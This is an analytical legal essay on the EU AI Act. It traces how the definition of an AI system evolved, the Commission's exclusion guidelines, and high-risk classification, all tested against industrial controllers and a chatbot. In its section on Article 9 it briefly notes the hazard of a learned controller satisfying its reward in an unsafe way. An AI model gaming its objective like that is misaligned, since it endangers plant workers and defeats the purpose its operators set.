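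Chatbots did influence the wording on objectives. In its 2024 explanatory memorandum, the OECD uses a large language model like ChatGPT as an example of implicit objectives, because nobody programs such a model's goals directly and it acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. But the change had precedents. In 2021 Poland wanted to allow for goals set by "a self-contained algorithm", and the Council removed "human-defined" from its article before ChatGPT appeared. The change makes no difference for a plant controller, since a setpoint of 80 degrees is an explicit objective.

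EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and adopted most of the OECD's wording. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and it may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The article's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

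Much of Recital 12, which explains the definition, is older than ChatGPT. It excludes systems based on rules that only humans have defined, as the Council did in November 2022. It describes inference as going beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", a phrase that goes back to the Slovenian draft. It names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable inference, but no longer mentions statistics or optimisation. It also confirms that an AI system can be a component of a product. That was already in the 2021 proposal, so the Commission had machines in mind from the start.

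The final definition is looser than the Council's in one respect. The Council put its limit on techniques in the article itself, while the final Act names techniques only in the recital, where they have less legal force.

### Two controllers under the drafts

The learned controller and the person-detection stop count as AI under every version, because both depend on machine learning. The PID loop and the model predictive controller are better tests of what each draft counted as AI.

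A PID loop met the second half of the 2021 definition because its output is a decision that affects a real tank. Whether it met the first half depended on how an engineer had tuned it. If she picked the gains of 2, 0.1 and 5 by hand, she used no technique from the annex, and the loop was not AI. But if a program found those same gains by searching for the smallest error, she had developed the loop with an optimisation method, so it was AI even though its formula was unchanged. Under Glauner's interpretation, a loop that averaged its sensor readings to reduce noise was AI however she tuned it.

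Two governments noticed the general problem, though not this example. Spain wanted to replace "is developed with" with "uses". Slovakia wanted the technique to be part of the finished product, so a tool that only helped during development wouldn't be enough to meet the definition.

The predictive controller met the first half of the 2021 definition in two ways. Vendors usually fit its plant model by regression, a statistical approach, and the controller calculates each move by optimisation.

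The Council's text of November 2022 excluded the hand-tuned PID loop, because that loop runs entirely on rules that a person defined. The automatically tuned loop was debatable, since a program had chosen the gains. The predictive controller was probably still covered. The Council described learning as "optimizing from data the parameters of the model", which is what vendors do with the results of a step test, and it still listed optimisation as a technique.

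The Parliament's article, read literally, would have covered even the hand-tuned loop, because the loop runs on a machine without constant human help, has an explicit objective and makes decisions that affect a physical environment. To argue that the loop was not AI, its maker could have relied only on a recital that distinguished AI from simpler software.

The final Act again excludes the hand-tuned loop and probably the automatically tuned one, although the word "solely" leaves some doubt about the latter. The predictive controller is harder to classify. Recital 12 counts the ability to derive models from data as part of inference, which describes a controller whose plant model a vendor has fitted to test data. But optimisation is no longer on any list, and engineers write the cost function and the operating limits. The case for exclusion is stronger when the plant model comes from physical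 equations. The Commission has since published guidance on borderline cases like these.

The 2021 proposal therefore covered more industrial software than the final Act does. It was narrower only in that it was limited to software. Glauner pointed out that it ignored AI that runs on hardware alone. The final wording closed that gap, but this matters little for old-fashioned controllers. A pneumatic PID controller, which calculates with air pressure, is certainly a machine, but it follows rules that humans defined.

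### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

Chatbots raised a different problem, which the definition of an AI system couldn't solve. The Act assigns most duties according to a system's purpose, but a language model that can answer questions about anything has no specific purpose.

The drafters first addressed general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, by exempting it in the Slovenian draft of November 2021. The Council of the EU proposed that these systems not count as having an intended purpose, so that putting one on the market would not by itself trigger any duties. A company that built one into a high-risk product would take on the duties instead.

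France reversed this within six months. On 17 May 2022 the member states discussed a French text that introduced a new definition of general purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. A note from the Council of the EU (2022) shows that Czechia was still adjusting the requirements that September.

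In the version the ambassadors agreed, the Council of the EU defined general-purpose AI by functions such as speech recognition, translation and "question answering". Providers of such systems would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems if their systems could be put to a high-risk use. The Commission would first adapt those requirements, within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith. The supplier of the language model behind an operator chatbot could therefore have avoided further obligations under these rules by ruling out safety-critical use, unless it had reason to expect misuse.

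After ChatGPT's release, the Parliament added a category of "foundation models", with extra duties for those that generate content. Wörsdörfer (2023) writes that both the Parliament and the Council wanted to classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. This slightly overstates the Council's position, given the exemption and the adapted requirements.

The final rules took shape very late. Before the fourth trilogue, in the autumn of 2023, negotiators had no concrete drafting on foundation models, only "potential landing zones", in the words of a Council of the EU note. Written compromise proposals were ready for the fifth trilogue, as a later note shows (Council of the EU, 2023), and that meeting ended with the December deal.

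The result was a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Under Recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law should keep these models "set apart from the notion of AI systems". Such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A language model falls under the new chapter, and a chatbot made by adding an interface to it is also an AI system. A neural network that can only run one distillation column is not a general-purpose model. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

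Because of this separate chapter, negotiators worried about chatbots did not need to broaden the definition of an AI system. They could regulate the models behind chatbots without changing anything for factories.

### Which changes could be a response to chatbots

The Act's broad definition of AI came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't be the reason that the Act covers industrial software. Governments narrowed the definition over the nineteen months after it first appeared. Drafts from before ChatGPT's release already included "infers", "content", the exclusion of human-written rules, and general-purpose AI.

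GPT-3 came out in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the officials who wrote "generative AI systems" in 2021 may well have been thinking of something like it. They may also have been thinking of fake videos, since the 2021 proposal already had a rule on deepfakes. The phrase doesn't affect whether the definition covers a valve controller, because the controller's output is a decision whether or not the definition's list of outputs also mentions content.

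The inclusion of implicit objectives, the OECD's addition of "content" and the final form of the chapter on general-purpose models could all be responses to chatbots. The chapter's final form very likely is, since its main elements date from 2023 and the Parliament's researchers explain the chapter using OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. None of these changes brought more industrial controllers under the law.

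It is harder to judge whether ChatGPT influenced the removal of the limit on techniques from the article, a change that came after ChatGPT's release and could matter to the maker of a predictive controller. Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that ChatGPT made legislators hesitate to tie the law to named techniques, though the sudden prominence of a new kind of AI might well have done so. The Parliament said it was aligning the definition with international ones, which Portugal had asked for in 2021.

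## The European Commission's guidance on which software is not AI

When the AI Act's definition of an AI system took effect on 2 February 2025, it was still unclear whether it covered predictive controllers. Four days later, the European Commission published the guidance that the Act requires, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it formally adopted on 29 July 2025 with no change of substance. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. According to the Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the guidelines will be updated in light of practical experience and new cases.

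### What industry and civil society asked for

The Commission consulted the public for four weeks in November and December 2024. It asked which parts of the definition were unclear and which software should fall outside it. The questionnaire mentioned two sources of confusion. One was statistical methods such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The other was systems that developers build with AI techniques but that stay the same once in use.

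The European Commission's consultation on AI definitions received nearly 400 replies, according to *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The Brussels think tank CEPS analysed the replies for the Commission. According to its *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), 47.2% of respondents were AI providers, companies that use AI or other industry bodies, 14.1% were civil society organisations and 5.74% were citizens. Only 4.96%, or about twenty respondents, worked in manufacturing.

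Respondents rated how much each part of the definition needed clarifying. The top score went to inference from 142 of them and to adaptiveness from 111, while 125 gave "machine-based" the lowest score. Many wanted the Commission to exclude rule-based programs, tax calculators, spreadsheet macros, and linear and logistic regression. Others worried that developers could escape scrutiny by relabelling AI as traditional software. The guidelines don't include the complexity threshold suggested by CEPS, under which only models with significant complexity and learning ability would count as AI.

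AIOTI is an alliance that promotes AI and connected devices in European business. In its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), it asked the Commission to exclude from the definition of AI any software that controls a mechanism by pre-defined rules, however many, as well as simple regressions and decision trees. It also wanted to exclude the safety components of machinery, because product-safety law already covers them, and any technique that doesn't change its model after deployment.

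The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, argued nearly the opposite in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence* (2024). It said that using a statistical method should not be enough to exempt a system from the Act, since the Act is supposed to be about risk. Its example was a credit-scoring system made of many logistic regressions, or even of groups of such groups. Each regression is a textbook method, but it isn't clear when the whole becomes a complex machine-learning model. CAIDP Europe, a civil society group, wanted a clear distinction between simple software and AI that affects people's safety or rights.

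### Why a frozen model can still be AI

The Commission divides the definition into seven elements, and an ordinary PID loop easily meets five of them, much as it met the Parliament's draft. Autonomy is especially easy to satisfy, since even a program that needs a person to type in every input qualifies, as long as it generates the output itself. A sixth element, adaptiveness, is optional. That leaves inference to separate AI from other software, as *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) also concludes.

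Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while in use, so the same input may later produce a different output. Article 3(1) provides only that a system "may" do this, and the Commission concludes that it isn't a decisive condition. Different outputs for the same input are also a poor sign of AI. If a PID loop's sensor reports a 3.8-degree error twice in ten minutes, the loop will probably send two different valve commands because its integral term has grown in between, even though the engineer's formula hasn't changed and the loop hasn't learned anything.

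A model that no longer changes can count as AI because the Commission considers both the building phase and the use phase of a system's life, and an element of the definition need not be present in both. The Act requires a system to infer *how to* generate outputs, and the Commission takes this to refer to the building phase. A spam filter, for example, does this inferring when it learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. It can still be an AI system even if it then applies the same fixed pattern for years.

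AIOTI's request to exclude every technique that stays fixed after deployment was therefore incompatible with the Act. The exclusion would have covered the person-detection stop, and also the learned controller if engineers stopped training it before connecting it to the column. It would also have covered many chatbots, because their language models usually stay fixed between updates.

Examples from *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), a guide written before the Commission's guidelines, show the difference between inferring an output and inferring how to produce one. A Java compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form a computer can run, can be enormously complicated, but it isn't AI because people wrote its rules. A system that decides asylum cases is AI if it learned from data how to decide them, but not if it applies rules written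 by people, even though a mistake would be just as serious for the refugee.

Hermanns and colleagues also imagine a program that uses pure logic to work out a method for deciding asylum cases and then applies it. Such a program would be AI, but they doubt that one can exist, and the logicians they asked weren't persuaded that it can. They include the example because Recital 12 names "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" alongside machine learning. This phrase would cover every program ever written if it were read broadly.

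The Commission reads the definition fairly broadly. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although they work from knowledge that doctors supplied and programmers encoded. Hermanns and colleagues had allowed that expert systems might be an exception to their test. But the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches, although the final Act had dropped optimisation from its examples. A predictive controller solves an optimisation problem every time it acts.

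### Four kinds of software outside the definition

The European Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner". It reasons that they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

Systems for improving mathematical optimisation are the most important group for industry. They speed up or approximate established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression". In one of the Commission's examples, a weather forecaster uses machine learning to approximate turbulence or the physics of clouds, so that a conventional simulation runs faster. In another, machine learning predicts the traffic on a satellite network and helps allocate power and bandwidth, with results similar to those of established methods. The learning in such systems is supposed to improve computational performance,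 rather than adjust the decision-making model "in an intelligent way".

Basic data processing follows fixed instructions programmed by people, without any learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples include a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales by region. The Commission excludes the dashboard partly because it doesn't recommend how to sell more.

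Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for problems that would take too long to solve exactly. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. It doesn't need to learn from past games.

Simple prediction systems are those whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission mentions forecasting a share price from its historical average, tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and a shop's daily sales. This resolves Glauner's complaint that a program could become AI under the 2021 draft by computing a mean.

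The guidelines also consider a system's age. The Commission writes that if people have used a system in an established way for many years, this could indicate that it does no more than basic data processing. The Commission doesn't specify how many years, or make clear whether it means the age of a particular installation or the age of the method. A new controller that uses a forty-year-old technique therefore might or might not count as old enough.

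A footnote to the age test adds to the confusion by referring to a separate rule that spares systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. That rule concerns the duties that apply to AI systems, whereas the age test helps to decide whether a system counts as AI at all. (The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, gave companies more time to meet certain obligations, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).) The law-firm blog Data Protection Report suggests a possible reason for the emphasis on long-established methods: the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks nobody fully understands yet.

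### Do the exclusions follow from the Act?

The exclusion of basic data processing clearly has a basis in the AI Act, because Recital 12 already leaves out systems that run only on human-made rules. There is a good case for excluding the guidance's chess program for the same reason if a person wrote its scoring formula. Software that uses an average is a little harder to exclude, since the average comes from data, but it is difficult to call it anything other than simple traditional software.

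The exclusion for optimisation is much weaker. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights group, criticised it the day after the guidelines came out. According to Recital 12, the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing, but the Commission writes that regression models have this capacity and still don't go beyond basic data processing. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls this a contradiction, and it appears to be one.

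ICCL also argued that the Commission excludes regression only when it serves to improve an optimisation method. On this reading, a logistic regression that helps decide whether somebody gets public assistance is still AI. ICCL was worried about such systems, which are simple but have serious consequences for people and which the Act lists as high-risk. The financial industry had reason to hope for the opposite reading, because insurers and lenders commonly use regression. Data Protection Report noted that many of their systems would escape the high-risk rules if regression didn't count as AI.

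Poretschkin finds both readings possible because the Commission's sentence is muddled. Fitting a regression is an optimisation because it minimises an error, but the same is true of training any other machine-learning model. Regression also isn't usually used to make another optimisation run faster. The drafting history doesn't settle the matter, because a Council draft named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique, but the final Act doesn't mention it as either AI or ordinary software.

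ICCL called the test of age "bizarre" and thought that a system's time in use should be irrelevant. Article 3(1) doesn't mention age. The Commission also applies the test inconsistently, since the early medical expert systems that it counts as AI are older than many of the programs it excludes. Age could at most be weak evidence that a method is simple, and a system that meets the definition is AI however old it is.

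ICCL also objected to the performance test for simple prediction. Read literally, the test depends on how well another method would perform. For example, if a well-controlled tank nearly always stays at 80 degrees, a program that always predicts the average temperature would do about as well as a large neural network, so the network would not count as AI. If the tank became harder to control, the same network might start to beat the average and count as AI. The Commission presumably had trivial programs in mind, but its wording is not limited to them.

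The blog Data Protection Report also noticed that the Commission includes expert systems but excludes heuristics because they follow rules set by humans, although both rely on what people already know. The blog's best guess was that systems with basic rules are excluded and those with complex rules are included, whoever wrote the rules, but the guidelines don't distinguish basic rules from complex ones. There is a similar tension over adaptiveness, which the Commission makes optional even though it excludes systems partly because they have little capacity to adjust themselves.

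### The five test systems under the guidelines

Poretschkin provides a scale that makes these cases easier to compare. It ranks learning systems by how much the data determine about the way inputs become outputs:

- At level 0, people fix everything in advance.
- At level 1, people fix the form of the equation and the data only supply its numbers, as in ordinary linear regression.
- At level 2, the data also choose among options that people have listed, such as which variables to use.
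- At level 3, the data build the structure itself, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree.
- At level 4, the system also learns its own way of representing the inputs, as deep neural networks do.

A system has the same level as its highest-level component. If the Commission meant to exclude regression, level 1 may be outside the definition, while levels 3 and 4 are inside and level 2 is uncertain. If it didn't, the definition could include level 1 and everything above it. The table applies the scale and the guidelines to the test systems.

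| System | Level | AI under the guidelines? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop, gains chosen by an engineer | 0 | No | People wrote the whole rule |
| PID loop, gains fitted to plant data | 1 | Probably not | Data supply only three numbers |
| Predictive controller, model and constants from physics | 0 | Probably not | People wrote the model and the cost function |
| Predictive controller, model fitted by regression | 1 or 2 | No clear answer | Depends on how one reads the exclusion for optimisation |
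| Predictive controller with a neural network in its model | 4 | Arguable | Learned model, but similar to the satellite example |
| Learned controller | 4 | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
| Person-detection stop | 4 | Yes | Image classifier trained on labelled examples |
| Operator chatbot | 4 | Yes | Language model trained to predict text |

The chatbot and the person-detection stop are easy to classify as AI, because the Commission names language models and image classifiers as examples. It did not adopt AIOTI's proposal to exempt the safety components of machinery. AIOTI had also argued that a product doesn't become an AI system just because it contains an AI model, any more than a laptop does when someone installs ChatGPT on it. The guidelines don't resolve this, so it isn't obvious whether the AI system is only the detector or also includes the robot arm it stops.

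The learned controller is nearly as easy to classify, because one of the Commission's examples of reinforcement learning is a robot arm that learns to grasp objects. Its maker might cite the satellite example, in which machine learning allocates resources about as well as established methods do, to argue that the controller isn't AI. That argument doesn't work for the column at ENEOS, because the plant adopted the controller after PID and the existing advanced control had failed at the task.

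A neural network trained to imitate a predictive controller could be hard to classify. It would produce almost the same valve moves in a fraction of the time, and the Commission excludes systems that "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods. But it would also be a deep neural network controlling a plant, and such networks are difficult to test. Its maker could reasonably argue from the guidelines that it isn't AI, although nothing in Article 3(1) supports that argument.

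A hand-tuned PID loop is not AI. It resembles the compiler in Hermanns and colleagues' example but is far simpler. If software fits the loop's gains to data from the plant, the loop moves up to level 1, and anyone who thinks level 1 is enough for inference must accept that it is AI. Few people would want that result, which is a good reason to think that fitting a few numbers in a fixed formula shouldn't be enough. But vendors fit predictive controllers, the hardest case, in much the same way.

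### The predictive controller fitted by regression

In the tank example, an engineer chose a straight-line model in advance and used regression only to find its slope, so the controller is at level 1. If the vendor's software also selects which of several hundred variables to keep, the controller is at level 2.

The maker of a predictive controller has several arguments that it isn't AI. The Commission names linear regression in an exclusion, as many respondents to its consultation had asked. It excludes physics-based systems that use machine learning to estimate parameters for an established model, which is close to what the controller does if its plant model comes from physical equations. The technique is also decades old, which helps under the test of age. The satellite example may be the most useful, because it describes a system that predicts demand and then optimises the use of limited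 resources, as a predictive controller does with steam.

The main argument against applying the exclusion is that Recital 12 of the Act counts deriving models from data as part of inference. The regression also supplies the model on which the controller bases its decisions, rather than speeding up the optimisation, so on ICCL's reading the exclusion doesn't apply. The Commission itself gives "the optimisation of some cost function" as an example of an AI system's explicit objective and counts optimisation methods among the techniques that enable inference.

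The maker's argument that its controller is not AI is stronger than the opposing argument under the guidelines, but weaker under the Act. A national authority that followed the guidelines would probably not regulate the controller as AI, but a court would not have to follow them.

An experiment by Poretschkin shows that small choices during development can affect whether software counts as AI. It used data on 150,000 borrowers to build two credit scorecards, both based on logistic regression. For the first, an algorithm divided the variables into bands and chose which to use, which put the scorecard at level 3. For the second, people did this by hand and only the final fitting was automated, which put it at level 1. The first is fairly clearly AI and the second may not be, yet they performed almost equally well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, each would rank the pair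 correctly about 85% of the time. The maker of a predictive controller could likewise move it down a level by having an engineer select the variables, without making the plant any safer.

The guidelines cover industrial control badly, but chatbots don't seem to be the reason. The Commission mentions GPT technology as an example of technology that generates content, and uses a company's virtual assistant to explain what an objective is, but neither example affects the exclusions. The argument over regression was mainly about lending and insurance, and the excluded examples come from weather forecasting, satellites, chess, shops and opinion polls. None is an industrial controller, even though whether predictive control is excluded depends on a sentence about regression.

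Industry didn't get the certainty it wanted, though the law firm Linklaters thought the guidelines should at least give some assurance that many traditional systems are not meant to be covered. Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reported that the German machinery association VDMA was still complaining in 2026 that the Act caused uncertainty and delayed the adoption of industrial AI. Its complaint was about the whole Act and double regulation rather than the definition in particular.

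The uncertainty matters less where the Act imposes no duties. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, and Data Protection Report advises companies to reverse the usual order by asking whether a system's use could make it high-risk or bring transparency duties before asking whether it is an AI system. A company whose predictive controller only saves steam may well not need to ask the second question.

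## What the EU AI Act requires of a controller and of a chatbot

If a plant's AI system isn't high-risk, the AI Act requires little of the people who make and run it. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 they haven't had to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The maker of a high-risk system must assess its risks, examine its training data, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

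### Two routes into the high-risk category

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and the product has to undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, which cover lifts, toys, medical devices, pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other things.

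EU product law has eight standard assessment procedures, known as modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Some laws allow this for certain products only if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU has officially recognised. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat these products as needing an outside assessment even if the manufacturer uses module A. Otherwise, manufacturers could choose their product's risk class by choosing a procedure.

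Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that this reading captures more AI systems than businesses may have assumed. But high-risk status doesn't force a manufacturer to hire an outside body. The machinery association VDMA proposed wording to make this explicit, and recital 20 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms it. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where a product law allows it.

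Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Point 2 of that annex, the one that matters for industry, lists safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If a system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, its provider can exempt it from the list but must document the reasons and register the system.

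### Old and new definitions of a safety component

Most controllers are parts of something larger, so whether they are high-risk usually depends on whether they are safety components. The 2024 definition covers a component that fulfils a safety function, as well as one whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property" (the failure clause).

The July 2026 amendment kept all of that and added that a component fulfils a safety function only if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people or property. In recital 7, the European Union explains that the old wording was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk. The recital excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety.

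The controller at ENEOS saves steam and does work that operators used to do by hand, so its purposes are optimisation and automation, both on that list. But if a wrong valve setting on such a column could burst a vessel, the failure clause would seem to make the controller a safety component anyway.

The optimiser's maker could answer that the list in recital 7 should be read as a general exemption, because the legislators wanted fewer high-risk systems and the amendment achieves little if every optimiser in a dangerous plant is still a safety component. This reading fits the text poorly. The list appears in an explanation of what a safety function is, and a recital can't override an article. According to the same recital, the term should cover systems that "could have an adverse impact" on health and safety, which is true of an optimiser that can burst a vessel. Even if the list is not a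 general exemption, the amendment still has some use, since an authority can't argue that software has a safety function merely because it sits inside a regulated product.

The Commission's draft supports this reading for products. In its example, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though efficiency isn't a safety function. Software that only adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill. Most smart thermostats, including the kind that Pew asked about, therefore fall outside the definition of a safety component.

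The maker decides what a controller is for, but calling it an optimiser in the sales brochure is not enough to avoid high-risk status, because that status can also depend on what happens when the controller fails. The Commission requires the danger from a failure to be more than theoretical, and it excludes purely financial loss and minor drops in service. A tank of paint that overshoots its target temperature by two degrees would not meet this test, but a reactor close to its pressure limit might.

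Ståhl and Romani (2026), by contrast, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that narrowing the definition any further could push critical systems, such as AI-supported braking on a forklift, out of the high-risk category.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, two months before the amended definition appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The draft still quotes the 2024 definition, but it explains "safety function" in almost the same words that the legislators then added. The draft isn't binding. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, predicted adoption of the final version at the end of 2026, and in early December there was still no sign of it.

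For regulated products, the Commission's examples are close to the test systems. One, a camera system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop, is almost identical to the person-detection stop. Another monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown, and a third predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures. The draft also includes systems that qualify only because of what happens when they fail, such as software that times lift doors and a crop sprayer that might not detect a person nearby.

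The Commission applies a much stricter test for safety components in infrastructure. Under Annex III, it would count an AI system as a safety component only if the system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. It excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency, and it wants assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

The basis for this stricter test is unclear. Article 3(14) defines a safety component once for the whole Act, and that definition includes the failure clause. The European Commission explains that point 2 exists because the failure of such systems could endanger people's lives on a large scale, but it then largely leaves out the failure clause.

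Its examples don't apply the stricter test consistently either. A traffic-control system whose "key advantage" is better traffic flow is high-risk under the failure clause, because a malfunction could cause collisions. A system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid is not high-risk, because it has no direct link to harm, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability. Detecting worn parts is on the list of safety functions, yet a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance is not high-risk, because independent safety systems keep running. A real-time translation tool for transport staff is high-risk, although it protects a road only very indirectly.

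The European Commission would also limit point 2 to cases where the user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has formally identified as essential under a separate directive on resilience. Member states needn't tell suppliers which organisations they have identified, so a supplier may not know which of its customers are critical entities. To address this, the Commission says suppliers can choose to comply for all customers, or a critical customer can demand compliance in the contract without explaining why.

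Lawyers and businesses have read the draft differently, depending on which part concerns them. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure rules a "narrow gateway". When the consultation closed in July, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported that business groups feared the guidelines would cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI.

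### The same controller in two plants

Suppose a company sells the same learned controller to a district-heating operator and a chemical plant. In the heating network, it sets the boiler temperature and pump speed. In the chemical plant, it sets the valves on a distillation column containing flammable butadiene. Either customer can use it as an optimiser, which saves fuel, or as a safety shutdown, which reads the same sensors but cuts off the heat if the pressure rises too high.

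District heating is on the Annex III list. Under the draft guidelines, the optimiser would still not be high-risk, because saving fuel is not a protective function. Under the Act itself, whether it is high-risk depends on the rest of the plant. If relief valves and automatic trips work independently of the optimiser, its failure only wastes gas or leaves homes cold. If nothing else would stop a dangerous rise in pressure, a court could well decide that the optimiser is a safety component.

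The heating shutdown is plainly a safety component, and it would be high-risk under point 2 if its operator is a critical entity. Point 2 would not apply if an operator not listed as a critical entity used the same shutdown on equally hot pipes. The shutdown might still be high-risk as part of a boiler or other pressure equipment.

Point 2 doesn't mention chemical production, and the product laws in Annex I don't include the Seveso III Directive, the EU law on major industrial accidents. The chemical plant's controller can therefore be high-risk only as part of a regulated product, such as a pressure vessel. Pressure-equipment law covers vessels, valves and assemblies that manufacturers sell, but not a plant that its user puts together on site. So whether the controller is high-risk may depend on whether it belongs to a particular piece of equipment or only to the plant as a whole.

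If the shutdown is part of regulated equipment, it closely matches the Commission's example of a system that predicts runaway pressure. The optimiser would be a safety component only under the failure clause, and its maker's best argument against that classification would again be good independent interlocks.

| Use of the controller | Route | High-risk? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| District heating, optimiser | Annex III, point 2 | No under the draft, arguable under the Act | Whether its failure alone could injure people |
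| District heating, shutdown | Annex III, point 2 | Yes, for a critical entity | Whether the state has designated the operator |
| Chemical plant, optimiser | Annex I | Usually not | Independent interlocks, and whether it is part of regulated equipment |
| Chemical plant, shutdown | Annex I | Yes, if part of equipment that needs outside assessment | Whether it belongs to the equipment or only to the plant |

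The Act sets duties by application, and this mostly works as intended, with more duties for shutdown systems than for optimisers. Its weakness is that it identifies dangerous applications through lists of products and public services. A butadiene column can kill people without being on either list. Other safety law still applies to the column, but the AI Act may add nothing.

### Articles 9 to 15 in a plant

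These articles contain the main technical requirements for high-risk systems. This section assumes that the learned controller is either a high-risk shutdown or an optimiser that the failure clause covers. The July 2026 amendments removed AI in machinery, including the person-detection stop, from the direct scope of these articles and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The articles are still the best guide to what the stop's maker will have to do.

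Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. Process engineers already do much of this, and the simulator work and trial runs at ENEOS are the kind of evidence Article 9 calls for. A provider would also have to look for hazards specific to learning, such as a reward that the controller can satisfy in an unsafe way. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The answer can be brief for a distillation column, but the question is relevant to a detector in a warehouse with teenage apprentices.

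Article 10's requirements on training data matter for industrial controllers too, although they look the least suited to industry. Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider has to look for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. Discrimination isn't a concern when a controller adjusts a valve, but bias in the engineering sense, a constant measurement error, can endanger people. If the temperature sensor read two degrees low while the controller was learning, the controller may have learned to run the column two degrees too hot.

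Gaps in the data are probably a bigger problem. Good operators keep a column away from its limits, so years of plant records may contain almost no examples of the emergencies that a shutdown system has to recognise. Article 10 also singles out biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The drafters may have been thinking of predictive policing, in which patrols produce the arrest records that direct later patrols, but the description also fits every feedback controller. In a column, for example, the controller's valve moves affect the temperatures it later reads.

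For the person-detection stop, the bias check is ordinary safety engineering. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of people, 20 of whom are crouching. A detector that misses 10 of the crouching people and 10 of the others finds 98% of people overall but only half of those who crouch. The same could happen with wheelchair users or people with dark skin. Checking for this may require sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, which the new Article 4a lets providers use if synthetic or anonymised data isn't enough.

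The engineering industry association Orgalim (2022) asked for changes to Article 10 and to Article 14, on human oversight, particularly with industrial AI in mind. Its paper came out in February, nine months before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots didn't cause any problems these two articles pose for industry. The concern with discrimination fits systems that judge people, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, much better than it fits chatbots.

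Article 11 requires technical documentation of the design, data and tests before the system goes on sale. Few safety engineers would want to install a shutdown system without this documentation. If the system is part of a product covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, one file can cover both the AI Act and the product law.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works. Providers and users must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. This is easy for the learned controller. If it records 40 eight-byte values every second, it produces about 5 gigabytes of data in six months, and most plants already store such data.

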